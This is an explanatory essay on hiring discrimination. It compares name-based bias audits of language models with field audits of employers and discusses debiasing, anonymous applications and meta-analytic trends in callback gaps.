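Some bias in recent models is easy to detect by swapping applicants' names and comparing the recommended salaries. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) put 80,000 salary questions to four models, with the applicant's name as the only sign of gender. All four recommended higher salaries for men, by between 0.14 and 0.56 standard deviations, and a wider range for negotiation, by about $3,000 on average. In five of the six models in *Automating inequality?*, names lowered the recommended pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while in the sixth, GPT 5.4, they raised it.

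### Whether a leftover association matters

Defenders of debiasing can reply that an association harms nobody until it changes a decision. A hiring program might use word vectors that still contain gender information without using that information. This is a fair objection to Gonen and Goldberg, who measured only associations, but it is weaker against the later work. Hofmann and colleagues and Bai and colleagues found bias in both associations and decisions. The scores, shortlists and salary recommendations in *Automating inequality?* are also decisions, although its 81% figure shows only that the text contains a signal. All of these decisions were simulated, so no real applicant lost a job.

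The size of the indirect cues' effect is less certain. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) varied the wording of the job advertisement instead of the résumé. They asked six small models to rate how well a job suited a candidate, and found that words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered women's ratings. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" had a larger effect, lowering the ratings of candidates who were not White. An auditor who used only neutrally worded advertisements would have underestimated both effects.

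The same researchers also found strong stereotypes in a word-association test. Yet when they removed the explicit statement of the candidate's race or gender from the prompt, they concluded that this label had been the main cause of the differences in ratings. Hiding the label would therefore have removed much of the difference in those models, even with the associations intact. The models were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and larger ones may be better at picking up indirect cues to race or gender.

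Post-training can also make a model's decisions more biased. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, studied hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations. They found that alignment, the training meant to bring a model into line with human values, increased the influence of these traits. If alignment had only hidden the models' bias, their decisions should have looked less biased.

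Defenders of debiasing also point out that people keep their associations after training. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) compare language models to people who consciously try to be impartial but still have implicit biases. If a leftover association disqualifies a debiased model, it should also disqualify a recruiter who has taken a course on bias. The hiding argument shows that a model's good result on a familiar test is weaker evidence than it seems, but the same is true of a recruiter's good answers on a questionnaire, so the argument does not show that people are easier to debias.

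In one respect the argument supports Mullainathan's side, because researchers found the dialect bias through the kind of repeated questioning that software makes easy. Once they know about a hidden bias, a developer can try to train it away. But the developer may do so only for dialect and leave biases triggered by other cues untouched, or the surviving associations may make it easier for the bias to return when a customer fine-tunes the model.

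To settle whether debiasing removes a language model's bias or hides it, researchers would need to audit the same model before and after debiasing, measuring how its hiring decisions respond to a cue that the debiasing did not target. Gonen and Goldberg compared results before and after debiasing but did not measure decisions. Hofmann and colleagues tested the effect of an untargeted cue on decisions, but they had to compare models that differed in more than their debiasing.

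## The view that procedures matter more than who decides

Mullainathan and his critics disagree about how well a developer can remove bias from a model, but both look for bias in the recruiter or the model making the decision. Other researchers think employers should focus more on the rules around the decision, such as what the recruiter sees about each applicant and who checks the results. They argue that a good procedure can produce fair decisions even when the recruiter is prejudiced or the model is biased, for as long as the employer keeps the procedure in place.

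The behavioural economist Iris Bohnet argued in her 2016 book *What Works* that it is easier to take bias out of an organisation's practices than out of people's minds. The sociologists Alexandra Kalev and Frank Dobbin came to a similar view from decades of company records. Some psychologists agree. Schmader, Dennehy and Baron (2022), in *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, describe bias as the outcome of a process and "not a static trait in an individual's mind". Someone may know a stereotype and still not act on it, for instance because a workplace rule makes them stop and think. The three psychologists therefore want any training to be combined with changes in policy.

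### Hiding names

The best-studied procedure is the anonymous application, which hides names and other personal details from recruiters until they have sent the interview invitations, so they can't turn anyone down for an interview because of a name.

In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. Three years later the public employment service launched a voluntary trial, which Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. About 1,000 firms joined, 62% of those invited. An agent chose suitable applicants for each vacancy, and the firm then received, at random, either ordinary résumés or ones without the name, address, gender, nationality, age, photograph and family details.

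The economists counted immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods as minority candidates. The gap in interview rates in favour of other candidates was 2.4 percentage points with ordinary résumés and 13 points with anonymous ones, according to *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the three economists belong to. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Early results in The Connexion's *Anonymous CVs don't work* show that minority candidates' chance of an interview fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 22, while other candidates' chance rose from 1 in 8 to 1 in 6.

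This probably happened because the firms that volunteered already treated minority candidates better than the firms that declined. When the participating firms could see a name and address, they seem to have made allowances for weak points such as a break in employment, which was more common among the minority candidates. An anonymous résumé still showed the break, but the firm no longer knew of any reason to overlook it.

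A compulsory rule might have worked differently, because it would also have covered firms that discriminate. A pilot in Helsinki offers some evidence. For most of 2020 the city hid the names, ages, addresses, language skills and places of study of applicants for 13 job titles, which it chose without input from individual managers. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot* (Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola, 2023) compared these jobs with the city's other jobs, before and during the pilot. Managers normally invited about 8% of applicants with Finnish-sounding names to interview and 4% of those with foreign-sounding names. The pilot raised the chances of applicants with foreign-sounding names by about 5 percentage points relative to the others, enough to close the gap.

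That estimate is less reliable than it looks. It is an average over 99 job openings, but the city verifiably anonymised only 44 of them, partly because staff had to remove the details by hand. If the pilot had no effect on the other 55, the effect on the 44 must have been around 11 points, almost three times the gap it was supposed to close. The city may have anonymised more openings than its records show, or managers may have behaved differently because they knew about the pilot. The result could also be partly due to chance, since the 99 openings led to only 62 recorded hires.

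A German trial helps to explain why the same procedure can have opposite effects. Eight organisations volunteered to hide applicants' identities for a year, and Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann (2012) reported the results in *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe*. Once recruiters could not see gender or migration background, neither made much difference to who got an interview. The effect of the change depended on how the organisation had treated applicants before. In two recruitment rounds, anonymity seems to have ended discrimination against women. In others it made no difference, or it ended an advantage for women or migrants, perhaps one that existed because the organisation had been trying to recruit more of them.

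This trial was not randomised. The economists mostly compared the anonymous applicants with people who had applied for similar jobs through ordinary applications, often a year earlier. In one round, migrants' chances of an interview appeared to rise by about 30 percentage points, but only about 24 of the 809 anonymous applicants (3%) were migrants. A comparison with other applicants from the same year showed no clear effect. The same team ran a randomised trial at a European research institution that was hiring new PhD economists. There, Krause-Pilatus, Rinne and Zimmermann found that women were more likely than men to get an interview with ordinary applications, and that anonymity removed the difference.

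These results count against the view that it hardly matters who decides. Hiding names helps minority applicants when recruiters are prejudiced against them, but hurts them when recruiters would otherwise make allowances for them. An employer therefore has to know whether its recruiters favor or disfavor minority applicants before it can tell whether anonymity will narrow or widen a gap.

Anonymizing applications can affect groups differently within one trial. Krause and colleagues note that in France, women competing with men for a job got more callbacks when applications were anonymous, while minority candidates got fewer. Anonymity can also change who applies. In Helsinki, advertising that hiring would be anonymous attracted more applications and raised the share from women, but not the share from people with foreign-sounding names.

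The evidence so far gives employers mild reassurance that hiding information doesn't make them choose worse candidates. Helsinki's anonymous recruits earned about as much and stayed about as long as its other recruits, although the numbers were too small to rule out a real difference. CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) reports that blind review at a large academic conference closed the gap in acceptance rates between students and senior researchers, and that reviewers' scores still predicted later citations.

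### What happens when the names come back

Anonymity changes what recruiters know but not their attitudes, so there is little reason to expect its effect to last once applicants are identified. Each of these hiring trials includes a small test of this, because recruiters learn who the applicants are at the interview.

The results are mixed. In Helsinki, the benefit for applicants with foreign-sounding names carried through to hiring. In an earlier trial in Gothenburg, Sweden, anonymity improved the interview chances of both women and applicants of non-Western origin, but only the women received more job offers. After meeting a candidate, a recruiter may have better evidence to go on than a name, or may simply discriminate at that stage instead.

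Employers can also drop the procedure. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, France abandoned its policy in 2015, partly because of the trial, without testing a compulsory version. Helsinki made anonymity optional in early 2021. The managers who kept using it were younger than the others, more likely to speak Finnish and less likely to be women. Kanninen and colleagues could not tell whether these managers were also less prejudiced, but if the managers most likely to discriminate opt out, a voluntary rule will miss the people it was meant for. Some of the German organisations went on hiring anonymously after their trial ended, according to IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*.

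### Judging candidates side by side

Changing the procedure can also make recruiters fairer without hiding who the candidates are. In *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (2016), Bohnet, Alexandra van Geen and Max Bazerman asked participants to act as employers and choose someone for a maths or a verbal task. The participants knew each candidate's gender and score on an earlier round of the task. Those who judged one candidate at a time followed stereotypes, favouring men for maths and women for verbal tasks, while those who compared two candidates mostly went by the scores.

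A single score is hard to interpret, so people rely on their beliefs about men and women. Another candidate's score gives them something to compare it with. Different people used each procedure in the experiment, so it does not show that comparing candidates side by side makes someone fairer to the next candidate they see alone. An employer would have to keep making the comparisons.

Bai and colleagues, by contrast, used side-by-side comparisons to bring out bias in language models. The two findings are compatible. Bohnet's candidates had different scores, so the comparison gave people a relevant reason to choose. In the tests of language models, the two people often differed only in the group their names suggested. Side-by-side comparison may therefore help when one applicant is clearly better but do harm when the two are equally good, as in a matched pair.

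### Making someone responsible

Most companies that want to reduce bias start with training. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) argue that these companies misunderstand how organisations work. When a company announces a new goal, its staff tend to keep their old routines. University departments now advertise their jobs openly, for example, but heads of department still ask their friends for names. If everyone shares responsibility for diversity but nobody has it as their main job, managers will neglect it whenever they have a production target to meet. Following the sociologist Max Weber's advice to executives, they propose appointing a specialist and giving that person authority.

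To test the idea, they combined a survey of 708 private American workplaces, covering which diversity programmes each had adopted and when, with the annual workforce reports those workplaces had filed with the government between 1971 and 2002. Diversity training, and rating managers on their diversity record, did not lead to more women or Black men in management. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains came after a workplace made someone responsible for diversity, through an affirmative action plan, a committee or a full-time member of staff. Training and mentoring also worked better in those workplaces.

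Affirmative action plans produced modest gains. They raised White women's likelihood of being in management by 9% and Black men's by 4%, and lowered White men's by 8%, according to Roberson, King and Hebl (2020) in *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality*.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because a company that appoints a diversity manager may already be more determined to change than one that books a training day. The study also measured who held management jobs, which depends on promotions and resignations as well as hiring, so its results can't be converted into a callback gap. The argument also implies that progress will stall if a company abolishes the post, but the figures cover what happens after companies create one, which is only indirect evidence of that.

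Audits give the general idea some support. Researchers sent about 84,000 fictitious applications to around 100 of the largest American companies, up to 1,000 each. TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says* reports that the companies favoured applicants with White-sounding names by about 10% on average, but some by more than 20%. A large company has many recruiters, whose personal prejudices should partly average out, so big differences between companies suggest that something about the company matters. That could be its hiring procedure, but it could also be its industry or where it recruits.

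### How managers get round the rules

A written rule may change nothing in practice. Dobbin, Schrage and Kalev followed 816 workplaces over three decades in *Rage against the Iron Cage* (2015) and argued that managers resist rules that limit their discretion. They describe a meatpacking company in the 1950s where White managers told Black workers they had failed a test that nobody had marked, then promoted White workers who had never taken it. In a later case in Ohio, managers testified that they had scored a multiple-choice test subjectively and that company policy was to destroy the papers afterwards.

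Roberson and colleagues summarise findings that the share of management jobs fell for every group except White and Asian men after workplaces introduced job tests, and that formal performance ratings reduced White women's share. Yet a job test is the kind of objective procedure that should help if procedures matter more than who decides. Dobbin and colleagues conclude that employers should make decisions visible and have someone monitor them, because people restrain their biases when they expect others to review what they did.

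Employers can ignore a public commitment even more easily than a test. Some minority applicants "whiten" their résumés by removing signs of their race. In one study, they did this half as often when a job advertisement said the employer valued diversity, but such employers discriminated too, according to Quartz's *Minorities in the US who whiten job resumes get more interviews*. The promise encouraged applicants to reveal information that could count against them.

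### People who decide with an AI's advice

Many companies use software to recommend applicants and leave the final choice to a person. The European Union's AI Act, which classifies recruitment as a high-risk use of AI, also emphasizes human oversight. This procedural safeguard works only if the person notices bad advice and overrules it.

In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés with the help of a simulated AI that favoured applicants of certain races. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's review of earlier work. Without AI advice, or with advice that favoured no group, they chose applicants of different races at about equal rates. The participants therefore corrected little of the software's bias, and using it led them to make biased choices that they had not made on their own. The doctors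 who used the hospital algorithm likewise corrected only a small part of its error.

An AI's bias can also affect people's decisions after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had people classify images in a simulated medical task, and some participants had help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Those participants kept making the same kind of mistake after the help ended. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot later found something similar with a social stereotype. After people saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, mostly White men, they became more likely to pick a White man from a set of photographs as the probable financial manager.

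Both experiments measured the effect soon after exposure, and neither involved real hiring, so they don't show that recruiters would keep such habits for months. But they suggest that a procedure's effects can continue after it ends. This also complicates Mullainathan's comparison, because a company can fix its software by replacing a biased model, but its recruiters may have already spent a year learning from the old one.

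### Whether updating a model is a procedural fix

Updating a model changes the decision maker, which is what Mullainathan had in mind. But many of the other ways to make a model fairer are procedures, and software makes them much easier to apply. Helsinki's staff had to remove personal details by hand and may have done so for fewer than half of the openings, whereas a program can do it for every application. An anti-bias prompt is also a kind of standing rule. People who resent such rules may leave a test unmarked, but a model can't do so out of resentment.

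However, automation doesn't remove the other clues. Maternity leave points to an applicant's gender, and fluency in a foreign language may point to an immigrant background. In France, recruiters could have guessed where applicants lived from the schools on their anonymous résumés. Language models may be at least as good as recruiters at making such inferences, for example inferring race from the name of a college.

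Using software also leaves room for evasion. A manager can no longer bend the rule for one applicant, but whoever sets up the software can delete the prompt or decline to install the corrected version, which affects every applicant. Many health care algorithms, for instance, were still in use years after the hospital study had shown how to repair them. The problem resembles the one Kalev and Dobbin describe, because no one with authority over the hospitals and developers was responsible for making sure the repair was installed and kept in place.

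Mullainathan largely agrees with them about this, since he called for a regulator, which would put someone in charge. His claim that software is easier to change than people and their claim that change needs supervision can both be true.

Supervisors also need a sensible measure of bias. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's rate counts as initial evidence of discrimination. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest applying it to a model's responses before an employer publishes a job advertisement. The employers in the 2004 résumé experiment would have failed this test, but GPT-3.5-turbo would have passed because it called back almost everyone. A regulator who relied on the rule alone would therefore have found no problem with the model.

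## Whether discrimination falls between repeated audits of employers and of language models

If people are as hard to change as Mullainathan argued, and software is easier, audits of employers should keep finding gaps of about the same size decade after decade, while audits of successive language models should find shrinking gaps. The evidence on race fits the prediction for employers well, but the evidence on gender fits it badly. The main audit of models found that one system from 2023 favoured White and male applicants and that no later system did, but most of the later ones favoured Black or female applicants instead.

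### How researchers estimate a trend

To look for a trend in hiring discrimination, researchers have to pool separate experiments in a meta-analysis, because nobody has sent the same applications to the same employers every few years since the 1980s. Different teams ran these experiments in different cities, for different jobs and with different methods.

Quillian, Pager and colleagues (2017), in *Meta-analysis of field experiments shows no change in racial discrimination in hiring*, gathered every available American field experiment on hiring discrimination against African Americans or Latinos. They found 28 experiments, with 55,842 applications for 26,326 positions. To study the trend, they focused on the 24 experiments since 1989, when such experiments became more common and better designed.

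In *Trends in Hiring Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities*, Quillian and Lee (2022) describe a similar analysis covering six countries. They first calculate a discrimination ratio for each experiment by dividing the majority group's callback rate by the minority group's. In the 2004 résumé experiment, the rates were 9.65% and 6.45%, which gives a ratio of 1.50. An applicant with a Black-sounding name therefore had to send 15 applications to expect as many callbacks as an applicant with a White-sounding name got from 10.

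They then take the logarithm of each ratio, so that an advantage counts equally whichever group has it. A ratio of 2 becomes 0.69, and a ratio of one half becomes −0.69. Finally they fit a line through the results:

ln(ratio) = α × year + β × study characteristics + u + e

The trend is α. The β terms capture the effects of features such as the country, the minority group, the type of job and whether actors applied in person. The term u is whatever else makes one study's result differ from another's, and e is sampling error, which is larger in small experiments. A study gets more weight the more precise it is:

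weight = 1 / (variance of e + variance of u)

The variance of u is the same for every study in a country, which stops one enormous experiment from drowning out the rest.

The analysis adjusts for study characteristics because a change in research methods can look like a change in employers. Suppose most early researchers sent actors to apply for restaurant jobs and most later ones posted résumés for office jobs. If restaurants discriminate more than offices, measured discrimination will fall over time even though no employer has changed. Adjusting for the type of job solves this, as long as some studies in each period covered both types. It can't correct for differences that nobody recorded.

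### Little change by race

In the American experiments since 1989, White applicants received on average 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latinos. Quillian and colleagues found no change in discrimination against African Americans over 25 years, and adjusting for applicants' education and gender, the research method, the occupation and the local labour market hardly altered this result. They found modest evidence that discrimination against Latinos had declined, but the Richmond Free Press cautioned that this trend may not be certain because few of the experiments included Latino applicants.

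Quillian and Lee's *Trends in racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring in six Western countries* (2023) added Canada, France, Germany, Great Britain and the Netherlands. It covers 90 studies with about 174,000 applications dating from 1969 to 2019. Across all six countries, the ratio rose by only 0.01% a year, or 0.37% after adjustment for study characteristics. The adjusted rate would raise the ratio by about a tenth over 25 years, but it is small enough to be due to chance. "On average, there has been no change," Quillian said in Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023).

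Some groups and countries did not follow the average. Discrimination fell in France, but from a very high level. After 2010, White applicants there still received 50% to 70% more callbacks than similar Black, Middle Eastern or North African applicants. Discrimination may have risen in the Netherlands. Across the six countries, the discrimination ratio for applicants of Middle Eastern or North African origin was about 40% higher after 2000 than in the 1990s. Quillian and Lee think the most likely causes are the terrorist attacks of those years, the wars that followed and the political argument over immigration.

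So employers can change within a decade, though in that case they changed for the worse. But other research that Quillian and Lee cite found that discrimination in the American labour market declined in the 1960s and early 1970s, when the country outlawed it. Most of the audits were done too late to measure that decline.

The evidence rules out a slow improvement more firmly in some countries than in others, because the analysis includes 30 studies from the United States but only six from Germany and seven from Canada. By contrast, Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, pooled experiments published between 2005 and 2020 and, by Quillian and Lee's account, found that discrimination against ethnic minorities in Europe had declined. Quillian and Lee point out that this analysis did not separate countries or minority groups, or adjust for changes in how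 researchers ran their experiments.

Nearly all of this evidence covers only callbacks. In *Meta-Analysis of Field Experiments Shows Significantly More Racial Discrimination in Job Offers*, Quillian, Lee and Oliver (2018) found only 12 comparable experiments in which actors went on to interviews and learned whether they got the job. Majority applicants received 52% more callbacks than minority applicants and 128% more job offers. Minority applicants who reached the interview therefore faced a second disadvantage about as large as the first (2.28 / 1.52 = 1.5). The amount of discrimination at one stage did not predict the amount at the other. An employer or its software could therefore close a callback gap and still leave much of the discrimination in hiring.

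### The same large employers, audited repeatedly

Comparing only the two most famous American audits would give the impression that discrimination had collapsed. In 2001 and 2002, White-sounding names brought 50% more callbacks than Black-sounding names. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), the audit of large companies mentioned in the discussion of hiring procedures, found a gap of 9% between 2019 and 2021.

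Much of the difference comes from which employers were tested and whether the gap is measured in points or as a percentage. Kline and colleagues sent about 83,600 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Both rates were much higher than in the 2004 experiment, so a similar gap in points is a smaller percentage difference. Very large firms may also discriminate less than others, as an experiment in Canada had suggested. Two other American audits, published in 2015 and 2018, found gaps of 2.6 and 2.4 points.

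*Do black lives matter to employers?* reports a much larger gap from around the same time. Researchers applied for jobs in Boston and Philadelphia on behalf of fictitious people who had worked in policing, firefighting or code enforcement. Before the killing of George Floyd in May 2020, employers responded to 24.5% of the White applicants and 17.9% of the Black ones. That gap of 6.6 points is three times the one at the large companies, although the two audits had similar overall callback rates. Since audits a year or so apart can differ this much, we can learn little about the trend by comparing any two.

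The study of large companies is also more useful because the team went back to the same firms. They applied to each firm in up to five waves, aiming for 25 jobs per wave, each in a different county. Each job received up to eight applications, half with Black-sounding names. Applications with White-sounding names had a higher contact rate in 12 of the study's 13 months, and the gap did not change detectably between waves.

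Each firm's measured gap is partly luck, because it rests on at most 125 jobs. Kline and colleagues compared waves to separate luck from real differences. Luck in one wave has no bearing on luck in the next, so whatever a firm's gaps have in common across waves must come from the firm itself. Their estimates imply that more than four fifths of the variation between firms persisted from wave to wave. A firm's gap also tended to be similar from state to state.

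The gap varied widely between firms. Its standard deviation, which measures how far firms typically lie from the average, was 1.9 points, almost as large as the average gap. The fifth of firms with the widest gaps accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost because of their names, and the fifth with the narrowest gaps accounted for less than 5%. The team identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black applicants, using a cut-off at which only about one of the 23 should be a false alarm.

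In 2024 the same economists graded the companies by name in a follow-up, which the Becker Friedman Institute, a university research centre, published and summarised in *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024). WRAL TechWire's *What Researchers Discovered When They Sent 80,000 Fake Resumes to U.S. Jobs* reports that the widest gaps were at AutoNation, a car retailer that contacted presumed White applicants 43% more often, and Genuine Parts, a car parts seller that contacted them 33% more often. A second audit of the same companies would be a good test of whether publicity changes an employer's behaviour.

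Kline and colleagues found that industry explained roughly half of the variation in firms' racial gaps. Among the other characteristics they examined, the best predictor of a small gap was centralised recruitment, in which calls to applicants for many different jobs came from the same few phone numbers. They suggest that such firms may replace individual managers' judgement with rules. This is a correlation, and centralised firms may also differ in other ways.

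Third-party hiring platforms, some of which advertise automated screening, seem to have mattered less. The paper reports that they explain 0.1% of the variation between firms, but that looks like a misplaced decimal point, because its standard deviations (0.59 points between platforms and 1.85 between firms) give about 10%. Either way, software was probably not the main source of the differences between firms.

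### A different trend by gender

Employers did change their treatment of women. *On the trajectory of discrimination* (Schaerer et al., 2023) pooled 85 audits from 1976 to 2020, with 361,645 applications. In jobs associated with men, and in jobs with no strong association, employers' preference for men declined over the decades and had disappeared from 2009 onwards. If anything, employers then slightly preferred women. But in jobs associated with women, employers discriminated against men about as much at the end of the period as at the beginning.

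The team had asked 312 scientists and 499 members of the public to predict the results. Both groups expected discrimination against women to have fallen, but they overestimated how much remained. They also failed to predict that discrimination against men in "female" jobs would persist.

Two American studies found that the average gender gap is now small. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) combined 37 audits from 1990 to 2022 and found no statistically significant gender discrimination overall, though it varied by type of occupation. At the large companies in the audit by Kline and colleagues, men and women had almost exactly the same chance of a response, because gaps favouring men at some firms offset gaps favouring women at others. The standard deviation of the gender gap between firms was 2.7 points. Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods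 tended to favour men.

The decline in discrimination between 1976 and 2020 may owe as much to new recruiters replacing old ones as to recruiters changing their minds, and the audits cannot separate the two effects. Most of the recruiters of 1976 had retired by 2020, and their successors grew up with different ideas about women's work.

### Few audits of employers since 2021

Evidence on employers becomes scarce just as evidence on language models begins. Quillian and Lee left out experiments with fieldwork in 2020 or 2021 because the pandemic might have affected hiring, and the audit of large companies ended in 2021. A survey project, *Hiring Discrimination in the Organisational Context*, collected 15,036 ratings of hypothetical candidates from 2,506 recruiters in Germany, Norway, Poland and Romania in 2024 and 2025, but these ratings can't extend a record of real callbacks.

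A new audit of large employers might measure discrimination by AI as well as by people, since many employers now screen applicants with AI. Gao and colleagues note that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells such software, must face class-action claims that it discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### Fourteen language models

The nearest equivalent for models is the audit by Gao and colleagues, which tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged the same 24,024 matched pairs in the race audit.

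The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, called back only the White-sounding applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding one in 443, which produced its 2.12-point gap. Of the other thirteen models, four had no statistically significant gap and nine favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, had the widest of these gaps.

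Running fourteen tests creates a good chance of at least one false positive, so Gao and colleagues also applied a stricter significance threshold, the usual 5% divided by fourteen. The two smallest gaps, in Google's Gemini-2.5-flash and xAI's Grok-4.1-fast, were not significant at that threshold. The other seven remained significant, as did the gap in GPT-3.5-turbo.

The gender results, from 48,048 pairs for each of thirteen models, follow a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, although the smallest of these gaps, 0.18 points, does not pass the stricter test. The largest was 5.80 points, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. That model called back roughly a quarter of applicants, about the same share as the large American employers did, with rates of around 28% for women and 22% for men.

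OpenAI supplied four of the models, which makes its record the longest:

| Model | Release | Callback rate in the race audit | Race gap, in points | Pairs in which the name changed the answer | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | 2.12, favouring White-sounding names | 5.8% | 1.92, favouring men |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 48% | 0.61, favouring Black-sounding names | 3.8% | 1.85, favouring women |
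| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | 13% | None detected | 11.7% | 0.68, favouring women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 78% | None detected | 7.4% | None detected |

Gao and colleagues suggest that early models repeated the prejudices in their pre-training text, that post-training overcorrected later ones, and that better methods have since brought models towards neutrality. The move towards neutrality fits the results for OpenAI's models but not for the panel as a whole. The newest of the fourteen models, Zhipu's GLM-5.1, favoured Black-sounding names by 1.60 points, and two others from early 2026 favoured them by 1.04 and 0.67 points.

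Even OpenAI's progress is less clear when measured by changed answers, which were more common with GPT-5.4-mini than with GPT-3.5-turbo. As with GPT-oss-120b, the changes were split almost evenly, with 871 favouring White-sounding names and 904 favouring Black-sounding ones. Callback rates may explain part of the increase, since a model that calls back nearly every applicant has fewer opportunities to treat two applicants differently.

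### Comparing the models with the employers

Gao and colleagues write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap exceeds the 1.6-point gap that Kline and colleagues found at large companies. But Kline and colleagues reported an average gap of 2.1 points, which is also the figure Keita and colleagues cite. In the original paper, 1.6 refers to other quantities, such as one estimate of how much the gap varies between firms. With the correct figure, the model's gap and the employers' gap are practically equal in points, although the model called back 91% of applicants and the employers 24%.

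From that similar starting point, the racial gap in OpenAI's models reversed in the 14 months between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, while American employers' preference for White over Black applicants did not change detectably in 25 years. This difference supports Mullainathan's claim that software can change quickly, but it is much weaker evidence that developers know how to remove bias.

One reason is that the starting point is a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models of roughly the same age, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three versions of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers gave each model 120 real résumés under different names or pronouns and asked whether it would hire the candidate. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. An earlier audit, by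 Veldanda and colleagues in 2023, detected no bias by race or gender, although Gao and colleagues criticise it for using résumés that differed in more than the name. GPT-3.5-turbo's preference for men may reflect that model, or the way Gao and colleagues questioned it, more than the models of 2023 in general.

Gao and colleagues report that models which favour White-sounding names also tend to favour men, and they take this as a sign that one kind of post-training shifted both. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps, recalculated from their published figures, is about 0.3 across thirteen models, but roughly zero without GPT-3.5-turbo. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had the largest gap by race and only a modest one by gender, and Claude 3 Haiku had the reverse.

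No one tested a particular fix, either. Between releases, a developer may change the pre-training text, the model size and every stage of post-training, and outsiders rarely learn the details. Size alone could matter a great deal. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which came out four months after Llama-3.1-8B and is almost nine times as large, had no detectable gap by race. Three of the four OpenAI models in the table also belong to different product lines, so the sequence does not show successive repairs to one product.

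The conditions of the audit further limit what it can show. Gao and colleagues switched off the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4-mini can do before it answers, which an employer might well leave on. GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, although both used the same postings and instructions. This gap is unexplained. The different names are very unlikely to have caused it, so something else probably changed between the two runs. Results can also depend on the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), cited by Keita and colleagues, found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic details to their prompts.

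A model can also favour one group in callbacks and another in pay. GPT-4o-mini called back women more often than men in the audit by Gao and colleagues. When Keita and colleagues had it estimate salaries in the role of an ordinary recruiter, its estimates averaged $899 more for the male version of the same résumé, though the male versions also had more assertive wording. All five models they tested estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for men. Most of the models that Gerszberg and colleagues tested likewise favoured women in hiring but recommended paying them less. Whether an audit found that bias against women had reversed or persisted would therefore depend on whether it measured callbacks or salaries.

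The repeated audits of both employers and language models mostly compare earlier recruiters and models with the ones that replaced them. The gender gap among employers closed as one generation of recruiters replaced another, and the gaps in language models changed as developers released new products. Neither set of audits shows what happens to a particular recruiter's or model's bias after someone tries to correct it.

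An audit of employers can stay useful for longer than an audit of a language model. The gaps at large companies were stable enough that Kline and colleagues could use the first three waves to predict the last two, and a regulator could use such results to decide which firms to investigate. Results for a language model can be out of date at the next upgrade. A company that moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Llama-3.3-70B in late 2024 would have gone from a 3-point gap in favour of Black-sounding names to no gap, perhaps without anyone there knowing about either result.

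## How long debiasing lasts in people

Researchers rarely measure how much of a correction lasts in people, which requires testing for bias soon after the correction and again later. *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) cites a count of 585 experiments on changing people's automatic associations, only 22 of which followed anyone beyond a single session. Nine of the 22 found a lasting change, seven did not, and six had mixed results.

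Experiments on debiasing people usually measure bias with a computer test. Fewer record whom an employer interviews or hires, and fewer still end with an audit, so there is less evidence about how debiasing affects real decisions.

### Exercises that wear off within days

Most of these experiments use the Implicit Association Test, which Bai and colleagues adapted for language models. In the test, people sort faces and words by pressing one of two keys. They get a positive score if they sort faster when White faces share a key with good words and Black faces share a key with bad words than when the pairings are swapped. Researchers interpret a positive score as an automatic preference for White people.

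One person's score can change a lot between sittings, and psychologists dispute how well the test predicts behaviour. The test is therefore not useful for labelling an individual as biased, as FitzGerald, Martin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*. Researchers often use it to compare groups, however.

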